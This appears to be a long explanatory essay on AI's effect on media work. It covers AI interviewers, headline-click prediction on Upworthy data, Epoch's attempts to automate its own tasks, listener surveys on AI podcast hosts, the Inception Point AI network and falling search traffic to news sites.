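Reporters can also keep asking the questions themselves and use AI as an assistant. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), people conducted three short practice interviews over video, the first without help and the next two with live AI assistance. The study focused on how the interviewers experienced the help, so it can't show whether their interviews improved. For the hospital story, an assistant with access to the board minutes could alert the reporter when an answer contradicted them. The reporter would still decide whether to raise the contradiction at once or let the manager keep talking.

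### Interviewing large numbers of people

AI interviewers are most useful to the media for interviews that no reporter would have time to do. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) puts the cost of 150 half-hour AI interviews at about $5,000, or $33 each, including $10 for the participant. The study's budget covered only 24 interviews with expert human moderators. A newspaper could use AI to interview hundreds of tenants about their landlords, then have a reporter call back the ten with the most surprising stories.

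GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reports that the news site Rappler first used its AI chatbot, Rai, to moderate focus group discussions. This kind of use might take work from market researchers, but it would not replace anyone at a newspaper that had never done interviews on a large scale, for example with hundreds of tenants.

Replacing the conversation with AI would save a podcast host only two of the 40 hours that the example episode takes, and the show would lose the part many listeners come for.

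### Challenging someone who may be lying

The research interviewers avoid confrontation on purpose. Geiecke and Jaravel instruct the model to welcome different views and avoid provoking a defensive reaction. This is good advice for learning what voters think, but a reporter who followed it would not challenge the hospital manager's claim that nobody saw the closure coming. Developers could write tougher instructions, but high grades for a sympathetic interviewer are no evidence that a tough one would work.

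*NewsInterview* (2024) simulates interviews with reluctant sources. One LLM plays a reporter, and another plays a source who holds a list of facts. After each question, the source model rates how persuaded it is from 1 to 5, which determines what it reveals. The reporter model's score rises with the number of facts it extracts. The game can show whether a model adapts its approach to a guarded interviewee, but a real official may respond differently because, unlike the source model, they have a job and reputation to lose.

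Findings from outside journalism are mixed. Jabarian and Henkel mention research in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts, and other research in which AI changed the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories. The debt calls seem closer to investigative reporting, since a debtor has something to lose by cooperating and can hang up.

### Access and trust

Interviewees were easy to find in all the large experiments. Applicants wanted jobs, participants in the academic studies signed up through survey platforms, and Claude users saw an invitation in an app they already had open. Reporters often need one particular person who gains nothing by talking. O\*NET gives high importance scores to arranging interviews and maintaining sources, which reflects how much of a reporter's job this work takes up. None of these experiments tested whether AI could do it.

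AI can identify likely guests and write them a polite invitation. The invitation itself may matter less than who sends it, because a well-known guest usually agrees to an interview to reach an audience or because they respect the host. If every show can send hundreds of well-written invitations, guests will probably pay even more attention to who sent them.

Confidential sources also need a promise of secrecy. A hospital manager who passed on emails, for example, may lose her pension if anyone finds out. A reporter can promise to keep her name secret and point to earlier sources who stayed anonymous. Software can produce the same words, but the manager would have to trust the publisher using it and every company that handles the recording. She may reasonably prefer to speak to a single reporter who takes notes by hand.

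Trust of this kind also builds over years. A source who has seen a reporter quote her fairly on small matters may call that reporter first when something serious happens. An AI system could keep a perfect record of every earlier conversation, and some sources might come to trust one run by a respected newspaper. For now, newsrooms that automate reporting seem to start where trust isn't needed. Press Gazette describes a trial at the publisher Mediahuis in which AI agents draw on parliaments, news agencies and politicians' social media posts to choose and write stories. Unlike the hospital manager, those sources have already decided to publish what they know.

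## Judging what is interesting

Someone has to decide that a story is worth telling before anyone reports it. AI can make some choices of this kind well. For example, a small model trained on readers' clicks can usually predict which of two headlines will get more clicks. There is much less evidence that AI can choose a good subject or guest, though people also find it hard to predict hits.

People often call this skill taste, which is too vague to test. For an interview show, it comes down to at least four decisions:

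- **Choosing topics and guests.** Which three of 20 possible guests would make the best episodes?
- **Finding the best minute.** Which passage of a long recording would make a stranger want to hear the rest?
- **Knowing what is new to this audience.** Midwives already know that maternity wards are short of staff, but listeners to a general news show may not.
- **Rejecting competent but dull work.** Which of ten accurate, well-written scripts should the producer throw away?

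A producer can check each decision against what listeners do, such as whether they finish the episode or click on the clip. These measures can conflict, as when a celebrity guest brings in thousands of new listeners but bores the regular ones, so a test of taste has to specify whose interest counts.

Journalism scholars have studied similar decisions since the 1960s. *NewsHomepages* (2025) lists relevance, timeliness and unexpectedness among the factors that make a story newsworthy, and uses the layout of news homepages as a record of what editors considered important. Applying these factors is harder than naming them, because whether a story is unexpected depends on what the reader already knows.

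### Why taste could become more valuable

In *How not to lose your job to AI*, a 2025 career guide from 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that AI will automate much of the work of making content. Deciding what to make and choosing what is good would then become more valuable.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a podcast producer receives 100 pitches, five of which would make excellent episodes. The producer shortlists 80 percent of the excellent pitches and, by mistake, 20 percent of the rest, for a shortlist of 23 that includes four excellent ones. AI then makes pitches so easy to write that 1,000 arrive, ten of them excellent. With the same judgement, the producer shortlists eight excellent pitches and 198 others. The share of excellent pitches on the shortlist falls from about one in six to about one in 26. If the producer let through only 2 percent of the weaker pitches,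 the shortlist would shrink to about 28, including the same eight excellent ones.

However, software that rejected weak pitches as reliably as a person would be just as useful. Taste becomes more valuable only if AI improves faster at making things than at choosing between them, and if few people choose well. Todd expects AI to struggle with tasks that have little training data, no clear instructions and results that take years to measure. Planning a new show fits that description better than picking a headline, which a website can test on thousands of readers.

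Todd advises people to develop their taste by "seeing what works over time". Developers can train a model on the same kind of feedback wherever someone has recorded enough of it.

### Predicting which headline people click

Between 2013 and 2015, editors at the US website Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same article, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports 17,681 headline tests in the public archive.

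*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses the archive to compare two ways of predicting the winner. Jung and An asked some models which headline would do better and trained others on the results of earlier tests. In one version of the training, the model saw the headlines for an article together and learned to match its probability for each one to that headline's share of the clicks. The table shows how often each method picked the winner in 2,892 later pairs whose click rates clearly differed.

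| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B, a small open model, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple statistics on the words in each headline | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Opus 5.5 is far more capable than either version of Qwen3, but it did only slightly better than the word statistics. Examples in the prompt didn't make up for a lack of training either. When Jung and An showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar pairs from earlier tests and which of each pair had won, it was right 71.2 percent of the time.

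In one pair of headlines for an article about Batman, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." drew clicks from 1.20 percent of the people who saw it, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew 0.27 percent. Opus and the untrained Qwen3 8B both picked the second headline, and the trained Qwen3 picked the first.

Question marks may explain some of the models' errors. On Upworthy, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one. The untrained Qwen3 favoured questions, and Opus estimated their disadvantage at less than half its actual size. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studied 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of the two headlines asked a question. In those tests, according to Jung and An, the LLM's unadjusted predictions recovered only 39 percent of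 the real effect. A chatbot's advice on headlines may therefore reflect what people say they like, which can differ from what they click.

The 86.5 percent figure overstates how well the trained model would do in a newsroom, because the test used only pairs with a clear winner. When the model had to pick the best of all the headlines for an article, about four on average, it was right 46.1 percent of the time. Some of those headlines performed so similarly that chance decided the winner. The data also come from one publisher, Upworthy, and are more than a decade old, and Jung and An did not test any editors on the same pairs. Upworthy's editors presumably ran thousands of tests because they couldn't reliably guess the winner, but they still chose the articles and wrote every headline themselves.

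Training on behaviour helped less with some other choices. Jung and An also tested models on three other kinds of data:

- **Likes on short videos.** On 200 new videos, a trained model that used the title and text from the frames was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for Sonnet when asked.
- **Clicks on news stories.** Sonnet picked a story the reader had clicked 28.7 percent of the time, against 21.8 percent for guessing. Once it knew what the reader had clicked before, it reached 38.1 percent. In a larger sample, a trained model with the same history did no better than Sonnet.
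- **Watch time.** The trained model was right about 56 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50.

The news result suggests that knowing the audience can matter as much as training. A producer who asks a chatbot for topics might get better ones by giving it the show's past episodes and listeners' letters. The watch-time result is more relevant to a podcast than headline clicks, since a host wants people to keep listening. The models had only text, so they may have missed what holds a viewer's attention, such as a presenter's face or voice.

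### Choosing stories and clips

At least one study has directly compared models with people at judging what is newsworthy. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) asked models and two expert journalists to identify the newsworthy policies among those San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had discussed. The journalists scored about the same as the best models, which scored 58.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of newsworthy policies found with the share of picks that were right.

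Neither did especially well. A third of the policies were newsworthy, so anyone who picked every policy would have scored 50. The journalists did not work in San Francisco, and a local reporter who knew which landlord was suing the city would probably have done better. Still, the models were useful as a filter. When the models suggested ten policies from a meeting, the journalists preferred that list to a random one 84 percent of the time.

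*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. An LLM's ratings of newsworthiness were usually within one point of people's ratings, but a reporter who used the system found it less helpful for deciding what deserved reporting time. The LLM rated vague descriptions of novel technology too highly and concrete projects with a clear effect on people too low.

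The evidence on podcasts is older and narrower. *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (2021) trained software to tell the quarter of podcasts with the highest engagement from the quarter with the lowest, and the software was right nearly 81 percent of the time. Leaving out the middle half made the task easier. Swearing and negative language were more common in the low-engagement group, but a podcast would not necessarily gain listeners by cutting the swearing.

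*PodReels* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could find podcast clips that matched a requested length, speaker, style or keyword, but a clip can match all four and still be boring. To test how well software picks the most interesting clip, researchers would have to publish clips chosen by software and by producers from the same recordings, then see which ones led more people to play the episode.

### How well anyone can predict a hit

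Some success may be impossible to predict, so AI's failures at predicting it don't show that people have a skill AI lacks. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Science*, 2006) describes an experiment in which more than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight separate groups, where each person could also see how often others in their group had downloaded each song.

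The top songs differed across the eight groups, so quality alone did not decide success. Songs that did best among the visitors who chose independently rarely failed in these groups, and the least popular ones rarely succeeded, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, for example, came first in one group and 40th in another, Watts wrote in the *New York Times* a year later.

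The experiment did not test the judgement of record company executives, but an executive who had heard "Lockdown" could not have predicted both results, and neither could software that analysed the recording. A few early downloads encouraged others to try the song, and the early listeners differed from group to group. Podcasts also spread through charts and recommendations, so a producer with several hits may have been partly lucky.

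The worst songs seldom did well, so someone who can recognise and reject them saves money, even without being able to pick the winner from the rest. An AI system that did only this would take over part of a commissioning editor's job.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Besides predicting other people's choices, an editor with taste has to recognise what is interesting in new material. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to this by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, but only one attempt per task and no human help.

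*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of Epoch's criteria on average. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to make its point, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

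GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reporter would make a similar mistake by dialling a wrong number and writing that the minister had refused to comment.

Newer models still fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

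These were research tasks, not media tasks. Writing a short report with a chart is fairly close to data journalism, but it is a poor test of the ability to choose a podcast guest. Still, each weakness would cause problems in a media job. A model that reuses ideas would suggest guests who have already been on many other shows, and one that misses the key finding might cut the best answer from an interview.

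A model's preference for its own work matters most if a producer has one model write ten scripts and choose between them, because the model may approve a dull script that a person would reject. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects was also too lenient, though it was judging quality rather than interest.

AI's judgement may improve quickly. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 scored in October, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

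### Ranking what exists and commissioning what does not

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or episode a user sees next, learn what people like from their behaviour. YouTube and Spotify record what people play, skip and finish, on a scale no editor could match. These companies have been automating taste for years, if taste means knowing what an audience will like.

One reply is that a recommender system can only rank what somebody has already made. It can find the listeners most likely to enjoy an interview with a midwife, but only after a producer has decided to record one. Listeners' past behaviour is also a poor guide to their interest in a subject that no show has covered. A commissioning editor has to imagine an episode and decide whether it is worth 40 hours of work.

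This reply becomes weaker as creative work becomes easier to produce. An LLM could write 1,000 episode ideas, and a model trained on listeners' behaviour could rank them. This could replace an editor only if the list included some excellent ideas, which is less likely because AI tends to produce similar work.

Studies of scientific research, where people also have to choose ideas before knowing how they will turn out, suggest that more ideas may not be enough. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with the work of human research communities. The proposals often identified the same problems as human papers but much less often the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin rated the AI ones below human work, with the smallest gap in presentation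 and the largest in chance of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weak rather than opportunities people had missed.

But training can improve a model's taste in research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a model learned from citations to judge which papers would have more impact, and it also worked on later papers and unfamiliar fields. The researchers then used it to train a second model, which proposed ideas with higher predicted impact than those of other strong LLMs. Predicted impact may differ from actual impact, and the researchers did not show that the second model's ideas were better than a good scientist's.

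*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found that models could also learn from publication records which untested ideas were worth pursuing. It argues that greater general ability does not replace this training, which fits the Upworthy result, where a tiny model trained on clicks beat Opus. In media work, AI's taste may therefore depend less on how capable the next chatbot is than on who owns the records. A large podcast company, for example, has data on when listeners stop playing each episode. It may also have years of rejected pitches, though it can't know how those episodes would have done.

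### A test of whether taste is still scarce

A podcast network could test whether AI can judge what is interesting as well as experienced producers can. The producers and an AI system would each choose topics and guests for a season, with the AI proposing its own ideas instead of ranking a list that people had drawn up. The same hosts and editors would make both sets of episodes without knowing who had chosen what. The network would then offer each listener one set at random and compare how many people finished the episodes and came back for more.

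The test would need many episodes because success depends so much on luck. Suppose the network compares episodes in pairs, and the AI's choice wins 12 of 20. If the two sides were equally good, the AI would still win 12 or more about a quarter of the time. It would win 120 or more of 200 only about 0.3 percent of the time, so that result would be much more convincing. But 200 pairs are 400 episodes, and at 40 hours each they would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Upworthy could test another headline in the time it took an editor to write one, which helps explain why AI has learned so much more about headlines than about commissioning.

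Taste could stop being scarce before AI can choose pitches better than the best producers. If beginners who followed an AI's suggestions did as well as veterans in this test, the network would have little reason to pay extra for a veteran's judgement. If the AI could only weed out the weakest ideas, veterans would still be worth paying, but each could review far more pitches.

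## Building and keeping an audience

Even a producer with excellent judgement needs people to listen. AI has made episodes, articles and songs much cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to enjoy them. Most podcast listeners tell pollsters that they would dislike an AI version of their favourite host. In experiments, people often rate AI work as highly as human work when they don't know where it came from, yet the networks that make AI podcasts in bulk have drawn few listeners per episode. Loyalty to a person protects some media jobs, mainly those of hosts who already have an audience.

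### Why audiences are scarce

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Reading and listening take time, so people can take in a smaller share of what is available as the amount grows.

Attention to a single medium can still grow. Weekly podcast listening in the US has risen from 170 million hours a decade ago to 773 million, according to Edison Research, a company that surveys audio audiences (Radio Ink, *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio*). But many shows compete for those hours. The podcast search engine Listen Notes indexes 3.78 million podcasts worldwide, about 490,000 of which had released an episode in 2026 (Barrett Media, 2026).

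Audiences are also divided very unequally. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. Podcasts meet the two conditions this requires: several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one excellent one, and serving another customer costs the performer almost nothing.

Suppose 10,000 people each have time for one interview show a week, and 20 hosts want to make one. If the hosts performed in 500-seat halls, all 20 could fill one. As a podcast, each show could reach all 10,000 people. If 6,000 of them prefer the same host, even slightly, the other 19 share the remaining 4,000, or about 210 listeners each. At 5 cents of advertising per listener, the favourite earns $300 an episode and the others about $10 each.

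Suppose that AI adds 180 more shows, and that they compete only for those 4,000 people. Each of the less popular shows then has about 20 listeners and earns $1. A person who spends 40 hours on an episode can't live on that, but a company whose software makes one for less than a dollar can still make a profit. The favourite host loses nothing in this example, but in reality some of the 6,000 would probably switch to a show on their exact hobby. Companies that mass-produce podcasts are counting on this.

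In the music download experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, early popularity attracted more listeners, so a host with a large audience may owe it to luck as well as talent. A competitor can't easily win that audience over by making a slightly better show.

### Why listeners stay with a host

A **parasocial relationship** is a listener's one-sided sense of knowing a host personally. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the idea in 1956, when television was still new. Podcasts suit it well because listeners hear the host for an hour every week, often through headphones, and pick up personal details such as a bad back or a daughter's exams. After a year, they know a good deal about the host, who doesn't know they exist.

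Point-To-Point Marketing and Strategic Solutions Research's *The Podcast Study 2026* (2026) found that 54 percent of the podcast consumers surveyed had grown to love their favourite podcast over time rather than immediately. If its host left for good, 56 percent would stop listening or seriously consider stopping, but 78 percent would keep listening often or sometimes while the host was on holiday.

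Advertisers pay hosts to read their advertisements and endorse their products because they hope some of this trust will carry over. In the same survey, 40 percent said they would be likely to try or buy something after the host personally endorsed it, compared with 27 percent for a recorded advertisement in another voice. People are poor judges of how advertising affects them, so the gap in actual sales may be larger or smaller. Many advertisers track sales by giving each show its own discount code and counting how often customers use it.

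An AI host can copy the manner of a friendly presenter. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) describes how the two synthetic hosts in Google's NotebookLM interrupt each other, often say "I", express uncertainty and keep reminding listeners of their rapport. Google designed them to suit as many people as possible, whereas a listener may love a human host for opinions that others can't stand. A human host's endorsement is harder to copy, because when a host recommends a mattress, listeners assume that the host has slept on it and would be embarrassed if it turned out to be bad.

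### What listeners say about AI hosts

Three surveys published in autumn 2026 asked Americans about hosts or AI. Talkers' *Edison* (2026) reports on a question Edison asked weekly podcast consumers. Sounds Profitable, the podcast industry's trade association, published its results in *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026). The third survey is the Podcast Study.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
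|---|---|---|---|
| Edison | Weekly podcast consumers | Their reaction if the host they like best "started using an AI-generated version" to present the show | 66% reacted negatively |
| Sounds Profitable | 5,473 adults | Whether AI-generated podcast hosts are acceptable | 51% unacceptable, 22% acceptable |
| Sounds Profitable | The podcast consumers among them | Whether they had used an AI assistant to help discover a podcast | 30% had |
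| Podcast Study | Those with a favourite podcast, out of 1,205 podcast consumers | How much the host matters to their listening | 82% said a big part of it or the only reason |

Edison asked listeners about losing a host they already like, and it would be surprising if they welcomed that. Their answers are weak evidence of how people would react to a new show that has had an AI host from the start. The reactions also vary in strength. Coats (2026), in *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap*, counts feeling deceived, upset, sceptical or betrayed as negative. About a third chose "deceived" and only 28 percent said they would feel betrayed. Another of the negative answers, "skeptical", was chosen by 32 percent, and a sceptical fan might well listen to the next episode to find out what it was like.

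The 51 percent in the Sounds Profitable survey is a share of all adults, including people who never listen to podcasts. Among monthly podcast consumers, 29 percent found AI hosts acceptable, compared with 11 percent of those who had never tried a podcast. Monthly consumers, whose opinions affect a show's audience, are therefore more tolerant than the general public, though most did not find AI hosts acceptable. Respondents objected less to AI behind the scenes, and 59 percent of adults accepted it for tasks such as translation and copyediting.

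People may use AI to find a podcast without wanting AI to present it. Of the podcast consumers surveyed, 18 percent still followed a show they had found through an AI assistant. But only 8 percent said they planned to use AI to find their next podcast, compared with 55 percent for YouTube.

All three organisations work for the audio industry, which makes most of its money from human hosts. The Podcast Study's sponsors, Crooked Media, NPR and PRX, all produce or distribute shows with well-known presenters. Their interest may have influenced which questions the pollsters asked and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. A survey sponsored by a company that sells synthetic voices might have asked whether people would listen to an AI read out local bus delays.

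Many respondents were also judging something they hadn't knowingly heard. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025) reports that 22 percent of weekly podcast consumers had ever listened to a podcast with an AI narrator. There's little sign yet that experience is making people more comfortable with AI voices. Sounds Profitable's *How Do Humans Feel About AI Voices In Podcasting?* (2025) cites surveys in which the share of audiobook listeners willing to try an AI narrator fell from 77 percent in 2023 to 70 percent in 2025. Interest in AI music also fell during 2025, though Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that about a third of those surveyed were indifferent.

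### What changes when people know it is AI

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. The two can differ a lot for AI. In a 2023 Swiss survey, only 29 percent of respondents said they would read news written entirely by AI. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) tested how people responded when they were given such news to read.

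Researchers divided 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland into three groups. One group read excerpts from political stories by the public broadcaster SRF, another read versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and the third read versions generated by ChatGPT. Participants rated the excerpts for credibility, readability and expertise before learning who or what wrote them. The three groups gave similar ratings, much as readers did in the blind comparisons of fiction. After learning the origin, the two AI groups were more willing to continue reading than the group with human-written news. They were no more willing than that group to read AI news in future, so learning the origin may only have made them curious.

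Other experiments found that labels do some harm. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants read articles about universal basic income, some of which ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note made people less confident that the article was accurate but had limited other effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews studies of labels, reports that a simple AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was required.

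A detailed disclosure of AI use can hurt a publisher more than a brief one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 readers, found that trust and subscription choices fell only when the disclosure was detailed. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a newspaper that explains exactly how it used AI may lose subscribers to one that discloses nothing, at least until readers find out. When Sounds Profitable surveyed people who had been surprised by AI content, or were unsure whether they had expected it, 48 percent said they felt annoyed or tricked and 24 percent were unbothered.

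In music, beliefs about the composer seem to matter more than whether listeners can hear a difference. Deezer, a French streaming service, commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that included a blind test with two AI songs and one by people. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 97 percent couldn't tell the AI songs from the human one. Yet 80 percent wanted services to label music made entirely by AI.

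Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-made clips to 178 people. They told some that AI had composed the music and others that it came from film soundtracks, and the soundtrack group liked it slightly more. Listeners' general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the clips. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred a calm AI track over a human one thought a person had composed the AI track. This belief may have made them like it more, or liking it may have led them to the belief, since people who dislike AI may assume that a person made anything they enjoy.

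Nearly all of these experiments measured ratings or intentions. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* is more useful because it also tracked what readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* did afterwards. Randomly chosen readers received a survey that drew attention to how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell, including their trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself. But their daily visits to its website and apps rose by 2.5 percent over the following days, and five months later 1.1 percent more of them were still subscribers, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. When fakes are common, a newspaper that checks its pictures apparently becomes more useful even to readers who trust it a little less.

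### How many people listen to AI shows

AI-generated music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of output. In June 2026 Deezer received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music would account for less than half a percent of all streams.

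However, Deezer itself has kept the figure low by removing AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners rarely come across one by accident. The figures don't measure how much AI music people would play on a service that recommended it.

Podcasts offer a test without such a filter, because some shows don't disclose that AI makes them. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes one such sports network, which publishes more than 2,000 episodes a day. It had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, which is fewer than three per new episode even if nobody downloaded older ones. Because the episodes weren't labeled as AI, listeners' dislike of AI labels can't explain the small audience. More likely reasons are the mispronounced names and factual errors that Podnews mentions, and the difficulty of finding any one episode among 60,000 a month.

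A few AI-voiced shows have found large audiences. In *The Epstein Files*, two AI hosts discuss more than three million documents linked to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The show started in February 2026, and The Conversation reports more than two million downloads. The Now Podcast's *An AI-Generated Epstein Files Podcast Just Hit 3.5 Million Downloads* says the show, created by Adam Levy, got 100,000 downloads within seven days. *The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama with AI voices, has passed a million downloads, and Podnews attributes its success to human oversight and care.

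These shows are strong evidence that listeners will sometimes accept an AI host. But in both cases the content was the attraction, not the host. Levy had a subject that was already in the news and more documents than any reporter could read, and people follow a drama for its characters and plot. We can't tell from either show whether listeners would come back every week for the company of an AI presenter.

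### Inception Point AI

The best-known attempt to build a business on AI podcasts came from Inception Point AI, led by Jeanine Wright. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025), it had eight employees, more than 120 artificial hosts and a network called Quiet Please. Software searched the internet for popular subjects, staff chose from these and assigned each a host, and the software generated the episode in about an hour. Subjects ranged from local pollen counts to the life of *Vogue* editor Anna Wintour.

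An episode cost $1 and needed only 20 listeners to make a profit, so Wright's company could serve groups too small to interest a human host instead of trying to produce a hit. It sold advertising through automated auctions, in which advertisers buy space across many shows without picking each one. Del Colliano, in *The Fake AI Podcast Boom*, describes this as selling cheap advertising space in bulk instead of earning loyalty.

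By late 2025 Quiet Please had about 175,000 episodes and 12 million downloads, or roughly 70 downloads per episode. That average is above the break-even figure of 20 listeners, but it is consistent with a few popular episodes and thousands that almost nobody played. The cost of $1 per episode must also leave out most of the wages, because 3,000 episodes a week would then cost $3,000, which wouldn't pay eight people. Breaking even on 20 listeners implies income of 5 cents per listener. If every download had earned that much, the total would have been $600,000 over about two years, or about $37,500 a year for each of the eight people before any other expenses.

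Wright told Podcast Business Journal there was "no way we're listening to the overwhelming majority of our content" before release, although the company did have someone review sensitive subjects such as health. A reporter for Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI* listened to 19 episodes and heard sudden groans, randomly repeated words and sentences that made no sense. When the audio worked, the episodes mostly restated basic facts that listeners could have got from a chatbot without the advertisements.

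Output kept growing for a while. On one day in April 2026 the company released 325 new shows, almost a fifth of all new podcasts, as Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reports. One of its Spanish biographies included a passage in which an AI tool repeatedly asked, in English, for clarification. That week the Podcast Index, a public directory, classified 45.7 percent of a day's new shows as possibly AI-made and 44.6 percent as probably legitimate. (The directory uses AI to make these classifications, so they contain some errors.)

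By September the company had changed its strategy. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that Quiet Please was down to 300 active shows and that the company had stopped trying to make money from them. Wright told the podcast *Lead Balloon* that some of the company's publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but he denied to Podnews that the catalogue itself had been a stunt or that the company had pursued volume for publicity.

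The company, now called Liquid Studios, says it transforms existing content. In October it began a trial that turns the daily Podnews newsletter into video, according to Podnews (2026). The newsletter's editor voices the videos, which contain no AI images, and a person reviews each one before publication. The company set out to do without human hosts and now offers to help them reach more people. Its production costs were already close to zero when it retreated from mass-produced podcasts, and cutting them further would not have brought in more listeners. Such podcasts might still be profitable for a competitor that made better ones or earned more from advertisers.

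### Readers who no longer visit

An audience can protect media workers only if it reaches them. Many people find news through search engines, and publishers earn money when those people click through and see advertisements or subscribe. If a chatbot or an AI summary answers their question, they may never click. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* describes this as a serious risk to publishers, because the answers often draw on journalism that the AI company did not pay to produce.

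There is evidence that AI summaries in search results reduce visits to websites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of those that didn't. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because they may appear for the kinds of question that lead to fewer clicks anyway. The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, that traffic from Google search to news sites had fallen by about a third in a year. Other changes to search and to readers' habits probably contributed.

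Reporters can lose their jobs because their paper loses traffic, even if AI can't do any of the reporting. Suppose a local paper spends three weeks finding out why a maternity ward closed. Within an hour of publication, anyone can get the answer from a chatbot, and the paper may earn too little from the story to pay for the next one. Rodrigo Zamith, co-author of *Journalism in the Age of AI*, considers this a bigger threat than AI replacing reporters (Moore, 2026, *AI's biggest threat to journalism isn't job losses, author says*). The exposure scores all miss this threat because they measure what AI can do with a job's tasks, not who pays for the job.

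The damage should be greatest where readers want a fact and don't care who provides it. A summary of an interview is a poor substitute for listening to it, and someone who follows a podcast in an app gets the next episode without searching. The Sounds Profitable survey found that AI assistants also send some listeners to podcasts. A host with a loyal following is therefore safer from this threat than a website that answers factual questions, such as how to renew a passport.

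### Who controls the audience

Even loyal listeners usually reach a show through a company that the host doesn't control. Podnews' *Reach of podcasts stays steady* (2026) reports that 63 percent of US podcast consumers had used YouTube for podcasts in the past year, 33 percent Spotify and 15 percent Apple Podcasts. Netflix reached 21 percent in its first year of carrying podcasts. A host with 100,000 subscribers on YouTube can't write to them if YouTube changes its recommendations or closes the channel.

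These companies also help decide how much competition human hosts face from AI. Deezer favours musicians by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations. The engineer behind the sports network has not found a podcast hosting company that will let him earn money from advertising, and relies on donations. Another platform could decide that cheap AI shows are good for business and promote its own. TheWrap noted in 2025 that Apple, Spotify and YouTube did not require podcasters to disclose their use of AI, so listeners who object to AI hosts may not know which shows to avoid.

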